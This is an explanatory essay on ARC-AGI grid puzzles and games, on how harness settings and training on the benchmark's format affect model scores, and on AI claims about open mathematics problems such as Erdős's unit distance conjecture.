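*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the general format. Each puzzle has at least two examples, and typically three. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours for each cell. The solver has two attempts to get every cell right. Random guessing is hopeless, because even a 3 × 3 grid can be filled in a billion ways.

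The examples never fully determine the rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) point out in *PotARCin* that one program for generating more grids of this kind also makes wider grids. The program divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. This rule fits all the examples, but nobody would guess it from them. Solvers are supposed to find the simplest rule that a person would see.

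### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. Skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough practice material. Suppose two systems each solve 80% of a set of puzzles, one after seeing only the three examples that come with each puzzle and the other after practising on a million similar puzzles. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

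A test score therefore measures intelligence in this sense only if the systems being compared had similar knowledge and practice beforehand. Chollet tried to ensure this when designing the puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practising one should not reveal how to solve another. The puzzles need no language or facts, only ideas that children usually have before the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. Some of the puzzles also stay hidden, so no one can train a system on them.

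*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. A mathematician who needed thirty years of study to solve a hard problem is still reasoning well when she solves it, so a low score on Chollet's measure would not show that a system cannot reason.

### Program search and training at test time

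The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force. The program had a list of hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape. It tried many chains of these operations and kept those that turned the first grid of every example into the second. With 100 operations, there are 100 million possible chains of four. The examples are an imperfect checker, since a chain can fit all of them and still give the wrong answer for the new grid.

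Language models did much worse at first. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that even on ConceptARC, an easier set in the same format, GPT-4 solved only 25%, while the program that had won the contest solved 52% and people solved 91%.

The best contest entry of 2024 reached 53.5% with a language model and a technique called test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, the system trains on that puzzle's examples and on altered copies of them, such as rotated or recoloured grids. This adjusts its parameters to suit that puzzle's rule. The system does learn from a few examples, which is what Chollet wanted to test, but its developers had also trained the model on grid puzzles beforehand and chosen alterations that suit grids.

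### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 beat all of these systems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the foundation that runs the contests, gives its results on 100 puzzles that were not public:

| | Less computing | More computing |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Puzzles solved | 75.7% | 87.5% |
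| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The second setting used about 172 times as much computing. The foundation had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so o3 was an expensive way to solve them.

OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles exist to teach solvers the format. The foundation had not tested a version without the training, so it couldn't say how much the training helped. The training is unlikely to explain most of the result, because contestants had been able to use the same puzzles for five years and the best had reached only 53.5%.

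Chollet had long argued that language models store millions of small procedures and fetch whichever one fits the prompt. On this view, they can't solve a new puzzle because that requires combining procedures in a new way. To explain o3's success, he suggested that the model searches through many possible chains of reasoning, each a sort of program in ordinary language, while a second model rates how promising they are. He compared this to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches through possible moves using a neural network trained to evaluate positions.

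Chollet presented this as a conjecture, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 works. He cited the enormous number of tokens as a sign of search. But dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 per sample in both settings, so the extra computing went into writing more texts of about the same length. A model that writes a single long text without any guidance would use just as many tokens if it ran 1,024 times and something then picked an answer. We therefore can't tell from the token counts whether a second model guides the reasoning while it is being written.

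A long reasoning text also doesn't show that a puzzle needed a long search. Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle using 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle.

Chollet had argued before that a search over programs, guided by a neural network, was the best route to general intelligence, so he did not mean his account as a criticism. His reservation was that o3's programs are only text. Running an ordinary program on the examples shows whether it works, but another model has to evaluate a reasoning text, and that model may be wrong.

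Other developers later built the checking step outside the model. Their software prompts a language model for a candidate solution, tests it on the examples, returns any errors to the model and repeats. In late 2025, a startup called Poetiq used this method to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

### Training on the format

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in early 2025 with the same format and more complex rules. Chollet and colleagues soon suspected that models had an unplanned advantage on both sets. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt contained only grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning text included the phrase "Target is Green (3)" and used "magenta" for 6, both of which match ARC's colour code. The digits alone don't indicate these colours, so the model must have learned the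 code in training.

This shows that text about ARC was in the training data, but not that any hidden puzzle was. The code appears in research papers and public software, so a model could learn it without practising any puzzles. Chollet and colleagues think the material helps models solve ARC puzzles, but they can't say by how much or whether developers included it on purpose.

Changing the code is a more direct test. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary experiment that replaced each digit with a symbol, for example 3 with @ and 4 with #. The rules stayed the same, but GPT-5.2 scored substantially lower on the public evaluation puzzles of both ARC sets, in each of two runs. The paper concludes that the model had been overfitted to the digits. Another possible explanation is that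 models find rows of punctuation harder to read than rows of digits. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 means grey and 5 means green, would distinguish between the two explanations, because the grids would still consist of familiar characters.

Training on generated puzzles can undermine a hidden test set even if none of the hidden puzzles leak. Suppose every rule in a benchmark is a chain of three operations from a list of 100, which allows a million rules. The testers pick some at random for a public set and others for a hidden one. A developer studies the public puzzles, works out the list and writes a program that generates three million random puzzles. The chance that a particular rule never comes up is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000, or about 5%, so a model trained on these puzzles will have practised about 95% of the hidden rules.

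Real ARC puzzles are more varied than this, since people write them one at a time. But Chollet and colleagues also say that a model can overfit to a hidden test if the public puzzles resemble it too closely. Practice puzzles are also easy to generate. *ARC-GEN* (2025) provides programs that produce new grids for the 400 public training puzzles, and the winners of the 2025 contest relied heavily on artificial puzzles. Mithil Vakde, who builds small ARC solvers, likes that ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles contain every concept its evaluation puzzles require.

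A system that has practised this much may still need some reasoning to work out which rule applies to a new grid. But Chollet set out to measure how well a system learns a new rule with little experience of anything similar, and this system is no longer doing that.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also reach the correct grid with a rule the designer did not intend. Beger and colleagues studied this with ConceptARC, which has 480 simple puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. They asked three reasoning models to write a rule with each answer, then classified those rules by hand, along with rules from an earlier study of people.

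In one puzzle, where digits stand for colours, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the digits that occur least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gives the right answer, but only because of how the colours are numbered. With different numbering, it could fail.

These are the results for puzzles in text form, with the models able to run Python code:

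| | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

(People scored 91% in the earlier report on ConceptARC. The 73% counts only their first attempts.)

o3 got slightly more grids right than people did. But its score falls to about 55% when we count only correct grids that came with the intended rule. People also wrote more often about objects and shapes, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values.

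The comparison with people has weaknesses. For about 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these rules had been unintended, the figure for people would be 26%, about the same as for o3. That is very unlikely, but the true gap may be smaller than 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, so they had no digits to sort. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from text.

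A model may not have used the rule it wrote to find its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the grids in more than 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rules useful evidence, though a model could still have made up a matching rule afterwards.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of text, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 did best, but it produced correct grids for only 29.2% of the puzzles, while it described the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini produced correct grids for 5.8% and described the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misread the size of the grid, so they could understand the rule and still get the answer wrong.

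Finding an unintended rule still took some reasoning, because Claude had to compare several examples and find a pattern that fitted all of them. But its answer doesn't show that it had the concept of a middle, or that it could find the middle of something other than a row of digits.

### Using a rule in other ways

Someone who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues tested this with the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, the model had to do five further things, each in a new conversation:

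- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair
- repair a pair that breaks the rule
- start from a finished grid and give one that could have led to it

On the ordinary task, five leading models from early 2026 scored between 63% and 89%. They passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

Part of this drop comes from requiring five passes at once, as with the strict scoring in *VAR-MATH*. Chance also plays a large role. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both runs. However, Beger and colleagues found that models often broke a rule in one test after writing a correct program for it in another, which strict scoring does not explain.

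Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. This suggests that familiarity with the public puzzles had helped a great deal. But the new puzzles may also be harder, since Beger and colleagues estimate that they fall between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. Each puzzle was kept if at least one of two or three colleagues solved it in the ordinary way, but there are no results for people on all five tests, so it is hard to say how bad 8% is.

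### Scores in late 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* shows how far models had come by November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% |

ARC-AGI-1 is saturated. Ten models released between June and November have the same score of 98.5%, so perhaps the remaining puzzles are ambiguous or contain mistakes. ARC-AGI-2 no longer separates the best models either. With 120 puzzles, a score of 95.8% has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the top three models are about two puzzles apart.

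ARC-AGI-2 still separates the weaker models. DeepSeek and Kimi K3 have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 but differ by almost 18 points on ARC-AGI-2. Both sets have the same format, so knowing the format cannot be enough to do well on the harder one.

The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of between two and ten who tried it. If ten people each had a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, there would be an 85% chance that at least two of them solved it. The 100% figure therefore shows that the puzzles are solvable, but it doesn't show that a typical person would solve them all, so it is not directly comparable with the scores above. People averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, so the best models now score well above the average person on this kind of task.

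The foundation's contest is a stricter test than the one behind its table of commercial models. To test a commercial model, the foundation sends the puzzles to the company's servers, which creates some risk of a leak. Contest entries are tested on a private set that no company has received. They run with limited computing power and offline, so they can't look anything up or call a larger model.

In 2025, the winning entry solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to results the foundation released on 4 December 2026. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the score came from the hidden part of the test. In January, Chollet and colleagues had written that reaching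 85% was now mainly a matter of engineering, which proved right, and that doing so efficiently would take new scientific ideas.

Running offline rules out leaks and outside help during the test, but teams could still practise beforehand. They had more than a year and a half to study the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and build systems to suit them. Chen's score is strong evidence that the system can solve new puzzles of this type, but not that it would do well on other types. The foundation's interactive games test that more directly.

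### Small solvers

Some much smaller systems, built only for these puzzles, also solve a fair number of them:

| System | Size | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 parameters | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's model | a small network | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | no neural network | – | 13% |
| NVARC | 4 billion parameters | – | 24% |

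The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some private, so they are only roughly comparable. All five are far below GPT-6.2's, but four beat GPT-4o's 5% on ARC-AGI-1 or come close to the best 2025 contest results on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC has no training before the test. It begins each puzzle with random parameters and looks for the shortest description that reproduces the examples, assuming that a short description has probably captured the rule. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a network from scratch in an hour and a half for that price. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system they built without any neural network. It searches for programs that compress the examples and costs $0.000035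 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, the 2025 contest winner from NVIDIA researchers, AlexNot reached 31.53%, more than either system alone.

These systems count against reading an ARC score as a measure of general intelligence. CompressARC learns each rule from a handful of examples with no earlier practice, so it does remarkably well by Chollet's standard of efficiency. But it can't add two numbers or answer a question. Chollet's definition allows for this because it also includes the range of tasks a system can learn, but a score on grid puzzles doesn't measure that range.

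Much of the knowledge in such a solver also comes from its developers, who designed it knowing that the puzzles involve shapes, colours and symmetry. Block made a similar point about his lookup machine, whose programmers had thought up every clever reply. The small solvers deserve more credit than the lookup machine because they find rules that nobody gave them, but their developers had already narrowed the search.

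GPT-6.2 also writes programs and proves theorems. Those abilities, rather than its grid score, suggest that its skill is more general than CompressARC's. The grid score shows that it can find an unstated rule from a few examples, at least for puzzles in a format it has probably practised.

How efficiently it learned to do this is unknown. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC methods, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. It compared them by cost, which anyone can measure. Chollet's definition also depends on how much practice a system has had, which no one can calculate unless the developer discloses how many grid puzzles were in the training data.

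## Games with no instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that come with no rules and no stated goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the grid-puzzle contests, launched it in March 2026 to test whether a system can learn something unfamiliar by trying things out. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. The best models scored under 1% at launch, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November. Part of this rise came from better models, and the rest came from software that preserves a model's earlier reasoning. The newest models need so few actions that they can't be trying things blindly, but the games are small closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

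### How the games work

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell, and the game then waits for the next action. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. The player gets no instructions. In a game called cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key rotates a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

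Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its offline contest. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different, to avoid the overfitting it suspected on the grid puzzles. It also tested levels with programs that act at random, aiming for levels that such a program would win at most once in 10,000 tries. Some of the easy first levels miss this target. A random program wins the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 tries.

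### Scoring a level

For each level, the foundation compares the model's number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. The technical report gives the level score as

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

The text of the report sets the highest possible level score at 115%, but the printed formula allows 1.15², or 132%. The table below follows the text. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions:

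| Model's actions | *h*/*a* | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 115% (the cap) |
| 20 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |

A model that doesn't complete the level gets zero. The foundation also stops a model after five times the baseline, here 100 actions, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. The total score is the average over all games.

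momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, objected that the squared penalty punishes anything below human performance for no good reason and makes the test close to a pass-or-fail measure. The formula does make slow success look like failure, but it doesn't explain the lowest scores. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Since a completed level earns at least 4%, the levels it completed can have carried no more than 0.43/4, or 11%, of the total weight. It failed most of the test outright.

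### How people can score both 100% and 48%

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this means that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten players completed r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. Overall, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

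A player who scores 100% is well above average, because the score is measured against a baseline set only by people who completed each level. The baseline is the median number of actions those people took, and the people who reach the last level of a hard game are mostly good players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. momom2 estimated between 40% and 80% from the foundation's graphs.

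The foundation first used the second-best player as the baseline. It switched to the median in April because a lucky early choice by one player could set a standard that others could not meet. At the same time, it raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%, so that strong levels could make up for a weak one. A model can therefore total 100% without quite matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes 100% as matching it on all of them. In a five-level game, a model that scores 115% on the first four levels needs only 70% on the last, which allows it about 20% more actions than the median player.

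### The scores and the failures behind them

These are scores on the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The provider adapter, which the foundation added in September, lets a model use its own company's system for managing memory.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
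| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(The June figure comes from Karten, in *Continual Harness*, and the standard scores for the last three models from Faisal.)

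In May, the foundation studied 160 recorded games to find out why the models were doing so badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures:

- *Noticing an effect without finding the rule.* In cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth action that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it in paint. It never put the two together to copy the pattern.
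- *Mistaking the game for a familiar one.* GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, an old game in which the player knocks down bricks with a ball. This resembles the mistake about the cowboy's horse.
- *Completing a level without understanding it.* In ka59, Opus completed the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered.

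With the provider adapter, Astra completes nearly every level in few actions, which it couldn't do if it kept missing the rules or carrying false ones forward. The first and third failures have therefore almost disappeared from these games. False analogies no longer lower Astra's score much, but it is less clear how often they still occur, because the foundation's September analysis doesn't count them. The analysis also doesn't explain what went wrong in the games that Astra failed with the standard harness.

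The harness may have caused some of the failures in May. In one game, Opus discovered after 227 actions that it could move a mirror line, but then started making up rules. GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect in the same game but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A player that couldn't remember its earlier reasoning would probably behave much the same way.

### Two settings

In July, OpenAI's researchers found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded their models' private reasoning after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past actions and the short notes it had written with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

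The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so only about 42 grids fit at one character per cell. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it, along with everything it had learned from earlier levels.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

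Since Sol played the same games both times, earlier exposure to them can't easily explain the difference. OpenAI doesn't report how much each setting contributed. It also tested only the public games, and results on those can be a poor guide to results on the hidden ones. ARC Prize reports that the third-placed entrant in its mid-year contest found this.

The results for GPT-6 Astra show an even larger effect on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score for each reasoning setting:

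| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this is 34 points better than maximum effort with the standard harness. If this setting really turns private reasoning off, there was little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from how the adapter manages the game's history.

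The adapter also made Astra cheaper to run. Its best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best run with the standard harness.

### Which score to compare

The foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface and must decide for itself what to write down. It also thinks a system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

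It also had reason to distrust harnesses because of a test before launch, in which it asked researchers to build them using three public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness's builders had supplied a strategy that suited some games, so the 97.1% partly reflected their intelligence.

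OpenAI replies that its settings contain no strategy for these games. The company trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and runs ChatGPT with the same settings, so testing without them creates conditions that are rare in practice. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, similarly objects to harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that are open to all customers, Noqta reports. The foundation now publishes both scores.

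The adapter score seems fairer than the standard score for judging whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and a model that can't do this faces a different task. The standard score partly measures how well a model leaves itself useful notes. This is a real skill, and momom2 had guessed that models would solve the games once training taught them to organise their own work in this way. The standard score also still separates the best models, whose adapter scores are all within three points of each other.

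Scores from the two harnesses are not comparable. OpenAI advertises the 99.9% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and many news reports compare this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement in two months, and no change of settings explains it.

### Few actions and a model of the game

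Trial and error can earn some points on these games. In a trial contest in 2025, the winner scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture. The runner-up scored 6.71% by mapping the states it had visited. Both systems explored as much as they could to come across a solution. Their scores were higher than those of every leading language model of March 2026, but they came from only three hidden games.

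This method can't explain Astra's result. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to complete the games.

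The comparison probably favors the model a little. Human testers received $5 for each game they completed and nothing for saving actions, and pressing a key to see what happens is quicker than working it out first. Astra could write at length before each action without hurting its score, which counts only actions. Running Astra also cost about $342 per game ($18,817 for 55 games), while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted.

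Because this scoring doesn't count thinking, the small number of actions doesn't rule out search. A model could work out the rules, then calculate the results of thousands of possible action sequences before acting. Astra's behaviour suggests something like this. Its notes record positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to find its way through a maze, fight guards, predict patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

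Astra had to work out the rules before it could search in this way, because nobody had given them to it. Such a search is much closer to planning than to sampling answers until a checker accepts one. It is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that language models have no world model, since he defines a world model by its ability to predict what an action will do. He could fairly answer that a maze with patrols is far simpler than a road.

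Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was also impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomes the symbolic models of the games as vindication of an approach he has long argued for. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks.

As with the grid puzzles, training on similar generated games could also account for some of the result. The foundation wants to discount such gains, but it doesn't say in its analysis of Astra whether OpenAI trained the model this way.

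The 2026 contest shows how much preparation can achieve. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, a research company, won with 72.56% using a system that can run offline. Its prize-winning mid-year entry used an open model with 27 billion parameters, which played by writing and running Python code. The team found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse, so not all of its success came from human strategies.

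### Skill on the grids and skill in the games

A high score on the grid puzzles is a poor predictor of success in the games. These models all solve at least 78% of ARC-AGI-2, by ARC Prize's figures:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.8% |

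The harness may explain part of the difference, since the scores are listed without the harness used for each. But even if better settings tripled DeepSeek's score, as they did Sol's, it would reach only 17%. Unlike grid puzzles, which supply examples and state the task, the games require players to gather their own evidence and decide what to aim for. Practice on grid puzzles may also contribute to the difference. Whatever the cause, these models' skill at finding rules in the grids didn't carry over to another test by the same designers, so success in the games may not carry over to the next kind of task either.

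The foundation is similarly cautious about Astra's result, calling it meaningful progress towards generalisation without claiming that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and real problems often have neither. The foundation plans its next test, ARC-AGI-4, for the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

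## Open mathematics problems and undeciphered letters

Open mathematics problems and undeciphered messages are a good way to test for more than memory, because a model can't recall an answer that nobody has written down. In 2026, language models disproved several famous conjectures, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and deciphered messages that people had failed to read for up to two centuries. If the problems really were open, the models can't have recalled the answers, but they may have reused known methods. Most announcements also leave out the failures. In a test of 68 hard problems chosen in advance, the best model solved two.

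### Ten problems that were already solved

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematics problems. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved, and in 2023 he began to collect them on a website.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom had not known about. This was a useful literature search, but the model had not solved the problems itself. Weil deleted the post.

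This mistake was easy to catch because GPT-5 had supplied references. It is harder to catch when a model presents a proof without citing its sources. A proof checker doesn't help, since it accepts copied and new proofs alike. Someone who knows the field has to search for the result, which may appear under another name or as a remark in a paper about something else. The model's own citations are unreliable. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, had experts review ten solutions by GPT-6 Astra in October, and they found the citations adequate in only four.

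The risk of an overlooked solution also depends on how much attention the problem has received. "Open" on Bloom's site meant roughly that at least one mathematician had looked for a published solution and not found one. For an obscure problem, that is weak evidence that no solution has been published. Specialists who have worked on a problem for decades are unlikely to have all missed a published answer.

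### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs. A fine square grid does much better. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, a step of 3/5 across and 4/5 up has length 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². There are 12 steps of length 1 in all, so each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 1. Finer grids allow more steps but need more points:

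| Grid spacing | Steps of length 1 | Points per unit square | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 12 | 25 | 0.77 |
| 1/65 | 36 | 4,225 | 0.43 |
| 1/1,105 | 108 | 1.2 million | 0.33 |
| 1/32,045 | 324 | 1.0 billion | 0.28 |

The number of steps is the number of points raised to the exponent in the last column, which keeps falling towards zero. Erdős conjectured that this happens for every arrangement, so that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture.

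*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified version of the proof. It replaces the grid with points from number fields, which are larger number systems. A point in an ordinary grid is a single complex number, with a horizontal and a vertical part, while each element of the number fields used here has *f* complex coordinates. The proof uses elements whose coordinates all have size exactly 1, because adding one of them moves a point by one unit in every coordinate. It then takes the grid points in a bounded region of this larger space and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane with many pairs one unit apart.

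The advantage comes from letting *f* grow. Suppose each extra coordinate multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of steps by 2, giving 1,000^*f* points and 2^*f* steps. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, the number of steps is about the number of points raised to the power 0.1, however large *f* becomes. The real gain is far smaller. The simplified proof yields about *n*^(1 + 6 × 10^−38) pairs, which is still enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin of Princeton has since raised the extra exponent to more than 0.014.

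As *f* grows, the grid could become too sparse, or there could be too few elements with all coordinates of size 1. The proof prevents the first problem by using an infinite tower of number fields in which the sparseness per coordinate stays bounded. It prevents the second with a counting argument. The factors of a suitable prime number can combine in a great many ways, but these combinations fall into a limited number of classes, so many of them must share a class. Comparing two from the same class produces an element of the right size.

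Most of these ingredients were known. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build such towers, and other mathematicians had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose. People had also counted elements of size 1, but only in a fixed number field. Alon and colleagues consider it new to let the number of coordinates grow without limit for this purpose. They identify two lemmas, one for each half of the construction, as the main new ideas. They also found the model's version needlessly complicated because it used many primes where one is enough.

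Most experts had believed Erdős's conjecture, which may be why nobody had put these pieces together. A writer for the Mathematical Association of America credits the model with supposing that Erdős was wrong and trying known approaches until one worked. The writer thinks a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians behind the *Remarks*, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people. Several of the experts thought a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample.

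### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

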